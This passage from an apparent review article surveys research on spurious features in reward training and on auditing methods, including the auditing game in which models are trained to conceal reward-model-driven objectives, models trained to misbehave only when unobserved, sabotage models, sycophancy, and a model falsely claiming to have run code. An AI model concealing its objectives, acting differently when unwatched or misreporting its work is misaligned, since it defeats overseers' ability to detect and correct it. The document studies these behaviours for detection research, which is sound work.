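| Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |

These shares correspond to about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 prompts. The ratio predicts which tasks need more counterexamples, but not how many they need. The first two ratios are barely distinguishable given measurement error, yet one task needed about five times as many counterexamples as the other.

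The figure of 0.5 is also easy to misread, because with that many counterexamples the policy's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt, like the policy in the last column of the first table. The counterexamples had taught it to ignore the dash but not to count spaces. Results on the target-only prompts were mixed in the other tasks too, and more counterexamples clearly helped only in the task with ratings.

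A variant of the experiment replaced sentiment with toxicity and used 19,968 shorter prompts and four tasks, with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42. Reward on the target-only and spurious-only prompts again rose with the ratio, though four tasks are few for estimating a trend. The researchers also trained a tiny model to write rising or falling sequences of digits. With 10% counterexamples, reward exceeded 0.9 out of 1 when the target was as easy to detect as the spurious feature, but not when the target was whether a prompt's first digit equalled its last.

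Cruz and colleagues caution that each experiment contained only one pair of features, whereas real tasks may contain many. They also discarded runs as failed training if the policy did badly on prompts with neither feature. This is realistic, since developers discard failed runs too, but it means the results describe only training that worked. The study covers only features of the prompt, so it does not show how much evidence would stop a policy from writing long answers or using exclamation marks.

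### Feature strength

Extractability predicts the outcome for one pair of features at a time. In more recent experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, researchers assigned each feature a single number. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the texts by language. They repeated the experiment for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features.

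Each contest has a margin D, the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature f instead of feature g when the two conflict. The margins fit a simple formula:

D(f, g) ≈ s(f) − s(g)

Here s is the strength of a feature, and the difference between two features' strengths gives the log-odds that the classifier favours the first over the second. For example, it would favour a feature of strength 9 over one of strength 6 by log-odds of 3, or about 20 to 1. Strengths estimated from the other pairs correctly predicted which feature the classifier favoured in a new pair 92% of the time.

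Features that run through a whole text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. This is a bad sign for reward training, where the target is often a quality such as honesty and the spurious feature is often stylistic. In smaller checks, reward models and models trained with DPO mostly learned the same feature as the classifier.

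The experiments also qualify the results from GPT-2. The number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. Cruz and colleagues could not separate the two because their dataset was always the same size. The researchers also ranked the features by which one a linear probe followed, and this ranking agreed only partly with the one from fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 0.63). How easily a feature can be read from a model's activations therefore only partly predicts whether the model will learn it.

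When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of training runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label. Retraining on identical data sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on. A single run could therefore give the wrong answer in these cases, which are the hardest to predict.

Some planted-feature experiments use a simpler test that reverses the correlation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on reviews in which every review that mentioned food had a sentiment of 3 or 4, then measuring accuracy on reviews with the opposite correlation. Low accuracy on this test suggests that the model relies on the feature, but the model may also have failed to learn the task. Testing each combination of feature and sentiment separately would help distinguish these explanations.

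### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good responses, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. The researchers planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. With nine datasets and Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, this gave 162 trained models.

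The table shows accuracy on broader test questions, averaged over the three model sizes, with 10% and then 90% of the training examples following the pattern:

| Pattern in the preferred responses | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic: answer is between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
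| Questions on a document: contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a document: answer comes late in the document | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Questions on a document: always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Planting common words or dates hardly affected accuracy. Accuracy fell most when training examples taught the model to reply "no answer", which is more a wrong approach to the task than a surface feature. In two of the three instruction-following datasets, most models had near-zero accuracy at both levels, so those datasets show little about spurious features.

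Shuieh and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning appears more susceptible to shortcuts in arithmetic. Their figures do not support this, because models trained this way became more accurate when more of the data contained the spurious pattern. These models were less accurate than those trained with the other methods at both levels of the pattern, but something else probably caused that, possibly the training settings. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data to DPO's one, at nearly seven times the learning rate. It may have changed the models more, which would also help explain why the "no answer" examples harmed it most.

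Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether a model has learned an output feature, because a model could put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. Counting the dates would measure this directly, but the published comparison doesn't include a count. It also lacks a baseline of models trained with no planted pattern, which would show how often dates appear anyway.

### From a few hundred pairs to a policy's format

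Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced a planted output feature from the preference data to a reward model and then to a policy. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed those containing the format under study, either bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it, so content could not explain the preference.

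They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on the resulting datasets and tested each on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. The table shows how often a reward model preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half. Each percentage comes from a separate reward model, apart from the first row:

| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
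| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The preference grew with the number of planted pairs, which is strong evidence that the pairs caused it. Even the largest share in the table is at most about 500 pairs. This was probably enough because the researchers had removed all other evidence about the format, and the formatted response won in every planted pair. In an ordinary dataset, some formatted responses win and others lose, so 500 biased pairs might have much less effect.

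Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models, three with planted biases and one without as a control, to train Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO. All four policies used more bold type and lists than the starting model, so some of the increase would have happened without the planted pairs. The policy trained with extra bold-type pairs used bold type more than the control policy did, and the planted pairs explain only this additional increase.

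They also compared offline DPO, which collects the policy's responses once, with iterative DPO and PPO, which repeatedly collect and score new ones, starting from a model that used less bold type and fewer lists. With the same number of queries to a biased reward model, both online methods increased the two formats more than offline DPO did. When a policy starts to use bold type more often, the next round contains more bold responses for the reward model to favour, so a small preference can build up. All the published online runs used biased reward models, so they do not show how much the formats would have increased without the planted pairs.

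### Removing a feature from the data

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove a natural bias. A reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs preferred the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. After they deleted the pairs that contained either format, these rates fell to 49% and 52.5%. The natural bias therefore seems to have come from those pairs. Because the filter removed 57% of the data, comparison with a reward model trained after deleting the same number of random pairs would have made this more certain.

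Losing so much data lowered accuracy on difficult conversations from 71% to 64% and on reasoning from 85% to 81%. The researchers got better results by giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalising any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced both preferences to 53% or less without lowering accuracy on either kind of question. They did not train a policy on the corrected reward, so its effect on a chatbot's formatting is unknown.

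In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) removed a feature from training data and found no effect on the policy. The data were multiple-choice questions in which the correct option came from a real document and a language model had written the wrong ones, so a policy could in principle learn to pick the text that looked human. A classifier using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, distinguished the correct options from the wrong ones slightly better than chance.

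Xin trained one policy on the original questions and a control policy on the same questions with every option rewritten by a language model. Xin then measured each policy's accuracy on rewritten questions before and after restoring one of the original wrong options. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the policy trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the control. Xin concludes that the policy did not exploit the feature within the training budget, which was 60 steps and one run of each kind.

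This is weak evidence that the feature was harmless. On the rewritten questions, the two policies scored 21% and 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so neither had learned much of the task. The test is also flawed because the wrong option that Xin put back was written by a language model, and favouring human text would have done little to make a policy choose it. A better test would include a wrong option taken from a real document.

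### Penalising length alone

In the experiments above, the researchers looked mainly for changes in the feature they had planted or removed. Lamparth and colleagues also measured what else changed when they penalised length. They used

adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

and trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with λ at 0, 4 and 8. Besides shortening responses, the penalty raised expressed confidence slightly. The table shows which abilities it affected:

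| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (calibration error) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 58% | 65% | 60% |

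Under the penalty, the policy became worse at answering open questions and at signalling which answers to trust. A developer who checked only response length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success, because multiple-choice accuracy did not fall. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of statistical significance.

Sycophancy, measured in the last row, showed no statistically significant change. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which may have left little room for an increase. Observational data had suggested that a length penalty might make a policy more sycophantic. In 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model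 and the prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as reward bias substitution. Reward models tend to penalise hedging, so dropping hedges already tends to raise the reward, and a length penalty adds to that gain. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the rise, but not that the reward for confidence did, since shorter answers may leave less room for doubts. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the adjusted reward depended more on confidence in the trained policy's responses. Additional runs in which the reward model scores a copy of each response without its statements of confidence would directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the rise.

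The size of the harm is also uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for open-ended accuracy is 29% to 52%, so the four runs must have differed considerably. The study used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### Testing more than one feature at a time

If removing one feature from the reward can increase another, an experiment has to measure both. Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether it improves the policy's true reward and whether it changes any other spurious feature. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward bias. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Twelve of the rest improved the trained policy's results, but the published results included too little about other features to rule out an increase in one of them. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test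 with at least two different starting models.

To learn how the rewards for different features interact, a developer has to remove them together as well as separately. Measuring more features is not enough. Suppose a reward model favours both lists and bold type, and a policy can use either to make an answer look organised. Removing the reward for one might lead to more of the other, while removing both might produce plain paragraphs. Testing this takes four kinds of training run: one with the original reward, one without the reward for lists, one without the reward for bold type, and one without either. Five features have 32 combinations, or 128 runs at four per combination. A developer could test only combinations of features that seem likely to interact, but might miss other interactions.

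### From artificial features to natural ones

The experiments with small models show that reinforcement learning can teach a policy to follow the wrong feature, and that which feature it follows depends partly on which is easier to learn. Their numbers are unlikely to carry over to modern models. The 1% of counterexamples that was enough for "film" and "movie" depended on GPT-2's ability to detect those words, and a modern model would probably detect a rating, or whether the number of spaces is even, more easily than GPT-2 could. A larger model might also detect honesty or correctness more easily, which would help it learn the target, but it could detect subtler spurious features too. Shuieh and colleagues compared models from 3 to 70 billion parameters and found the evidence on the effect of size inconclusive.

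The starting model affects the outcome of training, even among models of the same size. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its original training, were trained on identical responses and rewards in 16 paired runs but still reacted differently. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varies the starting model by fine-tuning copies to make a target behaviour more or less likely before reinforcement learning. A policy seldom learns a feature that its starting model almost never writes, so an experiment on a different starting model could miss a habit that a company's chatbot would learn, or find one that the chatbot would not learn.

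Planted features are useful for evaluating detection methods because the researcher knows exactly which examples contain them and can make them irrelevant to quality. Natural features are harder to isolate because they occur together and often carry some information about quality. For example, a length penalty may discourage useful explanation along with padding. If a policy becomes less accurate under the penalty, the extra words may have been contributing to its accuracy.

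## Tests of detection methods on models with a known hidden feature

Nobody can check a detection method's answer on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which features the model uses. Researchers therefore train a model to rely on a feature they have chosen, confirm that it does, and give it to an investigator who doesn't know what the feature is. Identifying the feature counts as a hit. The researchers also need models without the planted feature to measure false alarms, because a method that flagged every model would catch every model that has the feature.

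Even a sensitive method can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a method flags 90% of the models that use a spurious feature and 30% of those that don't. If 10 models in 100 use one, the method flags 9 of these and 27 of the other 90, so three quarters of its alarms are false.

### Hospital tags and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this design on image classifiers. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In the training images of one class, they planted a signal: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these moved to the class with the signal, they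 counted the network as spurious. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution highlights the parts of an input that matter most to the output. Concept activation measures how strongly the output depends on a user-defined concept. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

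Attribution and concept activation could both detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them directly, but they did poorly on the blur. When the researchers simulated being unaware of the signal by looking only at images without it, no method reliably exposed the networks that relied on it.

Attribution methods also gave false alarms. The researchers compared each attribution map for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity measure that gives identical images a score of 1. Average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for spurious networks and from 0.41 to 0.81 for normal networks, which ignored the tag, depending on the task and the attribution method.

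The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. One group received a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
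| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the spurious classifier. Without the warning, attribution and concept activation may have made people slightly warier, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. Concept activation also requires someone to think of the tag and supply it as a concept.

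### Differences that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that such similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, they scored a perfect attribution map and a map of pure noise with the measure that Adebayo and colleagues had used for known signals. The perfect map scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. This criticism applies to the similarity scores but not to the human ratings.

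Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier. For each of three planted artefacts, they trained 100 spurious networks and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They used 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

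On one image dataset, accuracy was 72% to 83% with attribution maps, 80% to 89% with influential training examples and 71% to 74% with extracted concepts. On the other dataset, accuracy with attribution maps was at least 98.7%. The maps worked almost as well on images that lacked the artefact and belonged to unaffected classes, where a person sees nothing unusual.

Explanations can therefore contain information about a spurious feature that people miss. The paper's claim about unknown features is weaker, because each classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same artefact it was tested on. An investigator with one finished model has no such collection, so a test on an artefact absent from the classifier's training would be closer to the investigator's problem.

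### Planted words in text classifiers

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text. They added invented words to film reviews and to comments labelled for toxicity, and made those words determine the label. In the simplest version, one word was enough. In the others, the label depended on whether two words were both present, or on their order.

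To confirm that a classifier used the planted words, they tested it on texts where only those words predicted the label. Classifiers trained with the planted words were at least 99.7% accurate, and classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then checked how many of the words that each attribution method ranked highest were planted ones. The table gives the range of this precision over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network:

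| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, summarised by its length | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, summarised by its average | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered copies of the text | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The gradient with respect to a word's numerical representation is a vector of several hundred numbers, which the analyst has to reduce to one. Using the vector's length works almost perfectly on BERT, whereas averaging the numbers can let positive and negative values cancel. LIME hides random words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. A method that finds single-word shortcuts may still fail on two-word ones. For example, multiplying the gradient by the input had a precision of 1.00 for single words in the LSTM but only 0.35 for one of the two-word shortcuts.

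Bastings and colleagues recommend choosing a method by planting the suspected kind of shortcut in a model of the type being investigated and testing which methods find it. That advice suits reward models, which also read text and return a number. But their test measured only whether a method finds words the model uses, not how often it highlights words the model ignores. It also can't cover features such as length, which is not a property of any single word.

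### Anthropic's auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports the test closest to reward training. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents claiming that reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reward 47 of the 52 behaviours and to teach the model to conceal its reasons for them.

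The model also began to display the other five behaviours, which this training had not rewarded, and to act on new biases described in a prompt. It had evidently learned a general tendency to act on what it read about reward models' biases. This differs from an ordinary spurious feature, which a policy can learn without any information about the reward model.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace an odd habit, ending poems with lines about the poem itself, to the reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52. The times below run until a team discovered that the model had learned about such biases:

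| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours worked | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd habits, then autoencoder features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | Partly written answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | None | Over 14 | Over 70 |

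All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining text they received. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so its advantage over team 4 came largely from the training data. Team 3 began the model's answers with words such as "I should remember not to mention" and let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for.

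Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it could not rule out that the developers had trained the model to show each behaviour separately. The comparison is imperfect because team 4 came from outside Anthropic and the teams differed in size.

The fastest result is also weaker evidence for sparse autoencoders than it seems. Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features it activated. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later used a small separate model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th in the results. But features helped where such searches usually failed, such as when the starting point was a response that only displayed a bias.

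Knowing what to look for mattered. Searches for "AI model" found the documents, but most keyword searches for a particular bias did not. Two teams spent time on the model's tendency to treat 2025 as the current year, and some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers it kept inserting. In ordinary reward training, no document lists the reward model's biases, so an investigator would have to infer them from preference pairs or scores. Access to the data would therefore help less than it did here.

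### An open copy that keeps its secret better

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The copy also displayed biases that its training had not rewarded, but it was much better at concealing its biases. The original model revealed information about them in 11.4% of samples when completing a sentence about "the assistant" and in 1.2% when writing the user's side of the conversation. Both rates were near zero for the copy.

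The researchers also examined a publicly available sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's answers, one was also active where the model displayed a bias, such as an unnecessary decimal or film recommendation. But the researchers already knew the biases and didn't run a blind game, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text. Its activity doesn't establish that the behaviours depend on it.

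### Comparing tools on 56 models

Replacing human teams with language-model agents makes larger tests possible. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, growing cheerfulness and invented citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO.

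The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target, usually had one additional tool, and finished with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool had 16 runs per model:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
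| Continuing a partly written answer, prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the agent often did not use a technique at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Averaged over the tools, the rate was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and been fine-tuned not to confess, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and been trained with KTO. In the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly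 four percentage points on both groups trained with KTO.

Access to a model's internals helps only if the investigator can form the right hypothesis from what it finds. On a model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 16 to 8, but prompts from the helper raised it to 15. On a model that wrote code to pass specific tests, the features pointed to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. A stronger investigator might make better use of the same features.

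### False alarms on clean models

*AuditBench* measures correct detections much better than false alarms. The agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and it never has to decide whether a model has no planted behaviour. False leads still lowered its success rate. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these instead of the planted behaviour.

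*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why these tests need clean models, which lack the hidden behaviour. The researchers trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answer, and five matching clean models that never did so. They tried ten prompting techniques, including partly written answers. These drew out the behaviour from some of the models trained to misbehave, but at rates indistinguishable from those in the clean models. Without that comparison, each such response would have looked like a successful detection.

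In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues included clean models in a blind test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained for sabotage and flagged neither of the two clean ones. The result is encouraging, but the sabotage models were not trained in concealment, and a method that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both in this test a quarter of the time.

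### Are planted features easier to find than natural ones?

A common objection to all these tests is that planting a feature leaves traces that ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide strong evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and took the difference between their activations on the first few tokens.

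The average difference was often enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding it to the model's activations made the model write text resembling the training data. An agent given these results identified the broad subject for 91% of the models using at most five questions, compared with 39% for the best agent without them, which used fifty questions.

The traces appear to come from overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones greatly weakened the traces. When the two kinds were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject, though some models learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace, so a tool that relies on these traces could do well on models with planted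 facts and fail on a chatbot whose habits came from a large mixture of preference data.

Other aspects of the tests make planted features harder to find. Researchers train many of the models to conceal their behaviour, whereas a chatbot that overuses bold type does so openly. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to detect, in which case a tool's failure to find them is little evidence against the tool. Kane and colleagues selected seven of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* for their own tests, based on how clearly each displayed its planted behaviour.

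Kane and colleagues' own method, which offers some evidence on natural behaviours, fine-tunes a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances should learn to display it more readily than one that does not. Updating 5% of the parameters separated all five of their planted models from the clean ones. The method failed when it updated too few parameters for the models to learn anything, or so many that all of them learned the behaviour.

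The next test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search through many prompts had found this behaviour, but no angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs. Updating 5% of the parameters produced the false claims at 64% of the level reached by updating all of them, and produced neither of the other two behaviours. However, safety training may also have made those two harder to learn. A comparison on Gemma 3 27B largely avoids this problem. Gemma, which is known to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so with 5% of the parameters updated, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds.

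The method can therefore detect some behaviours that nobody planted, but the investigator must already suspect the behaviour to write the examples. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

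## Investigations of deployed chatbots

A developer investigating an odd habit in a deployed chatbot can use the reward signals, the training data and millions of real conversations, but has no deliberately planted feature to check the explanation against. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used these three sources to find out why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

OpenAI's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company concluded that the habit came from a reward for a playful personality. As in the invented exclamation-mark example, this conclusion combines three separate claims: that the reward favoured creature metaphors, that the models use them, and that the reward caused the models to use them.

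### From a word count to a personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

These figures support the claim that the policy displays the feature. With so many responses, chance is an unlikely explanation, but users may have started asking about different things. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give a rough idea of how much such a change can matter. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from GPT-5.2's users and from GPT-5.4's own users, then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The rates differed by at most a factor of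 about 2.5. A 175% rise is a factor of 2.75, so different conversations might account for much of it.

A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found the goblin mentions concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt tells the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

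This shows where the policy displays the habit, but the reward need not be the reason. The prompt itself asks for playful language and for attention to the strangeness of the world, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. Comparing model versions helps here. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives these changes in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, taken from OpenAI's charts:

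| Personality | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Mentions under Nerdy rose about 40-fold. If the prompt and the people using it stayed roughly the same, a rise that large must come from a change in the model, but many parts of training could have caused that change.

### The same tasks with and without the word

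OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. Codex, its coding agent, helped compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing outputs within a task controls for differences between tasks, as a fixed effect for each prompt would in a regression. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

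This is good evidence that the feature correlates with the score, because it comes from the actual reward and training outputs. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, since outputs with "goblin" may also be more playful, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness.

OpenAI could test whether the reward favoured goblins in particular or whimsy in general by replacing "goblin" with an equally whimsical word, such as "pirate", and scoring both versions. A lower score for the "pirate" version would mean that the reward favoured goblins in particular. If the scores were equal, the reward was probably working as intended, and removing it would also remove some of the personality that OpenAI wanted.

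The 76.2% figure also counts only the direction of the difference in each dataset, not its size. The smallest number of datasets that could produce this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. That would be weak evidence if OpenAI had searched through dozens of reward signals, but the concentration of mentions in Nerdy was already a reason to suspect this one.

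### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but responses written without the prompt also mentioned goblins. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

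The result shows that the policy displays the habit outside the condition in which it was rewarded. Transfer could explain this, but mentions would also rise together if another reward or a batch of training data encouraged playful language everywhere. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would distinguish these explanations. In production, mentions rose 40-fold under the Nerdy personality but only 1.6-fold under the default, which is hard to reconcile with equal transfer. The two results may both be right, since training tasks and live conversations differ in many ways.

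Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such a habit spreads in two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always included the word "goblin", using one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under other prompts. The habit spread widely when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly within the training prompt when it was learned under some others. When the training prompt was a playful one, the rate of mentioning "goblin" was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under the others.

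The researchers repeated the experiment with sycophancy, reward hacking and short reasoning. A habit generally spread less if the training prompt had moved the model's activations further from their usual state. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A habit learned under a personality prompt can therefore spread beyond it, but is far from certain to. These experiments trained the models on example answers instead of with a reward, so they support only part of OpenAI's explanation.

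Example answers may have contributed to the tic words in OpenAI's models too. The company uses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes playful outputs more common, some of these outputs contain "goblin", and a later model learns to use the word by imitating them.

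If this is right, the habit could continue after the reward that started it is gone. But finding the words in the data shows only that the model could have learned them there. A useful baseline would be how often the same words occur in examples written by people.

### Retiring the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring a personality removes its prompt but doesn't change the trained model. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins at the average rate of the other personalities, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds without any change to the model.

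GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when Nerdy was off. The Nerdy prompt cannot explain that increase, so the habit probably came from training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The reward, the fine-tuning examples or both could be responsible.

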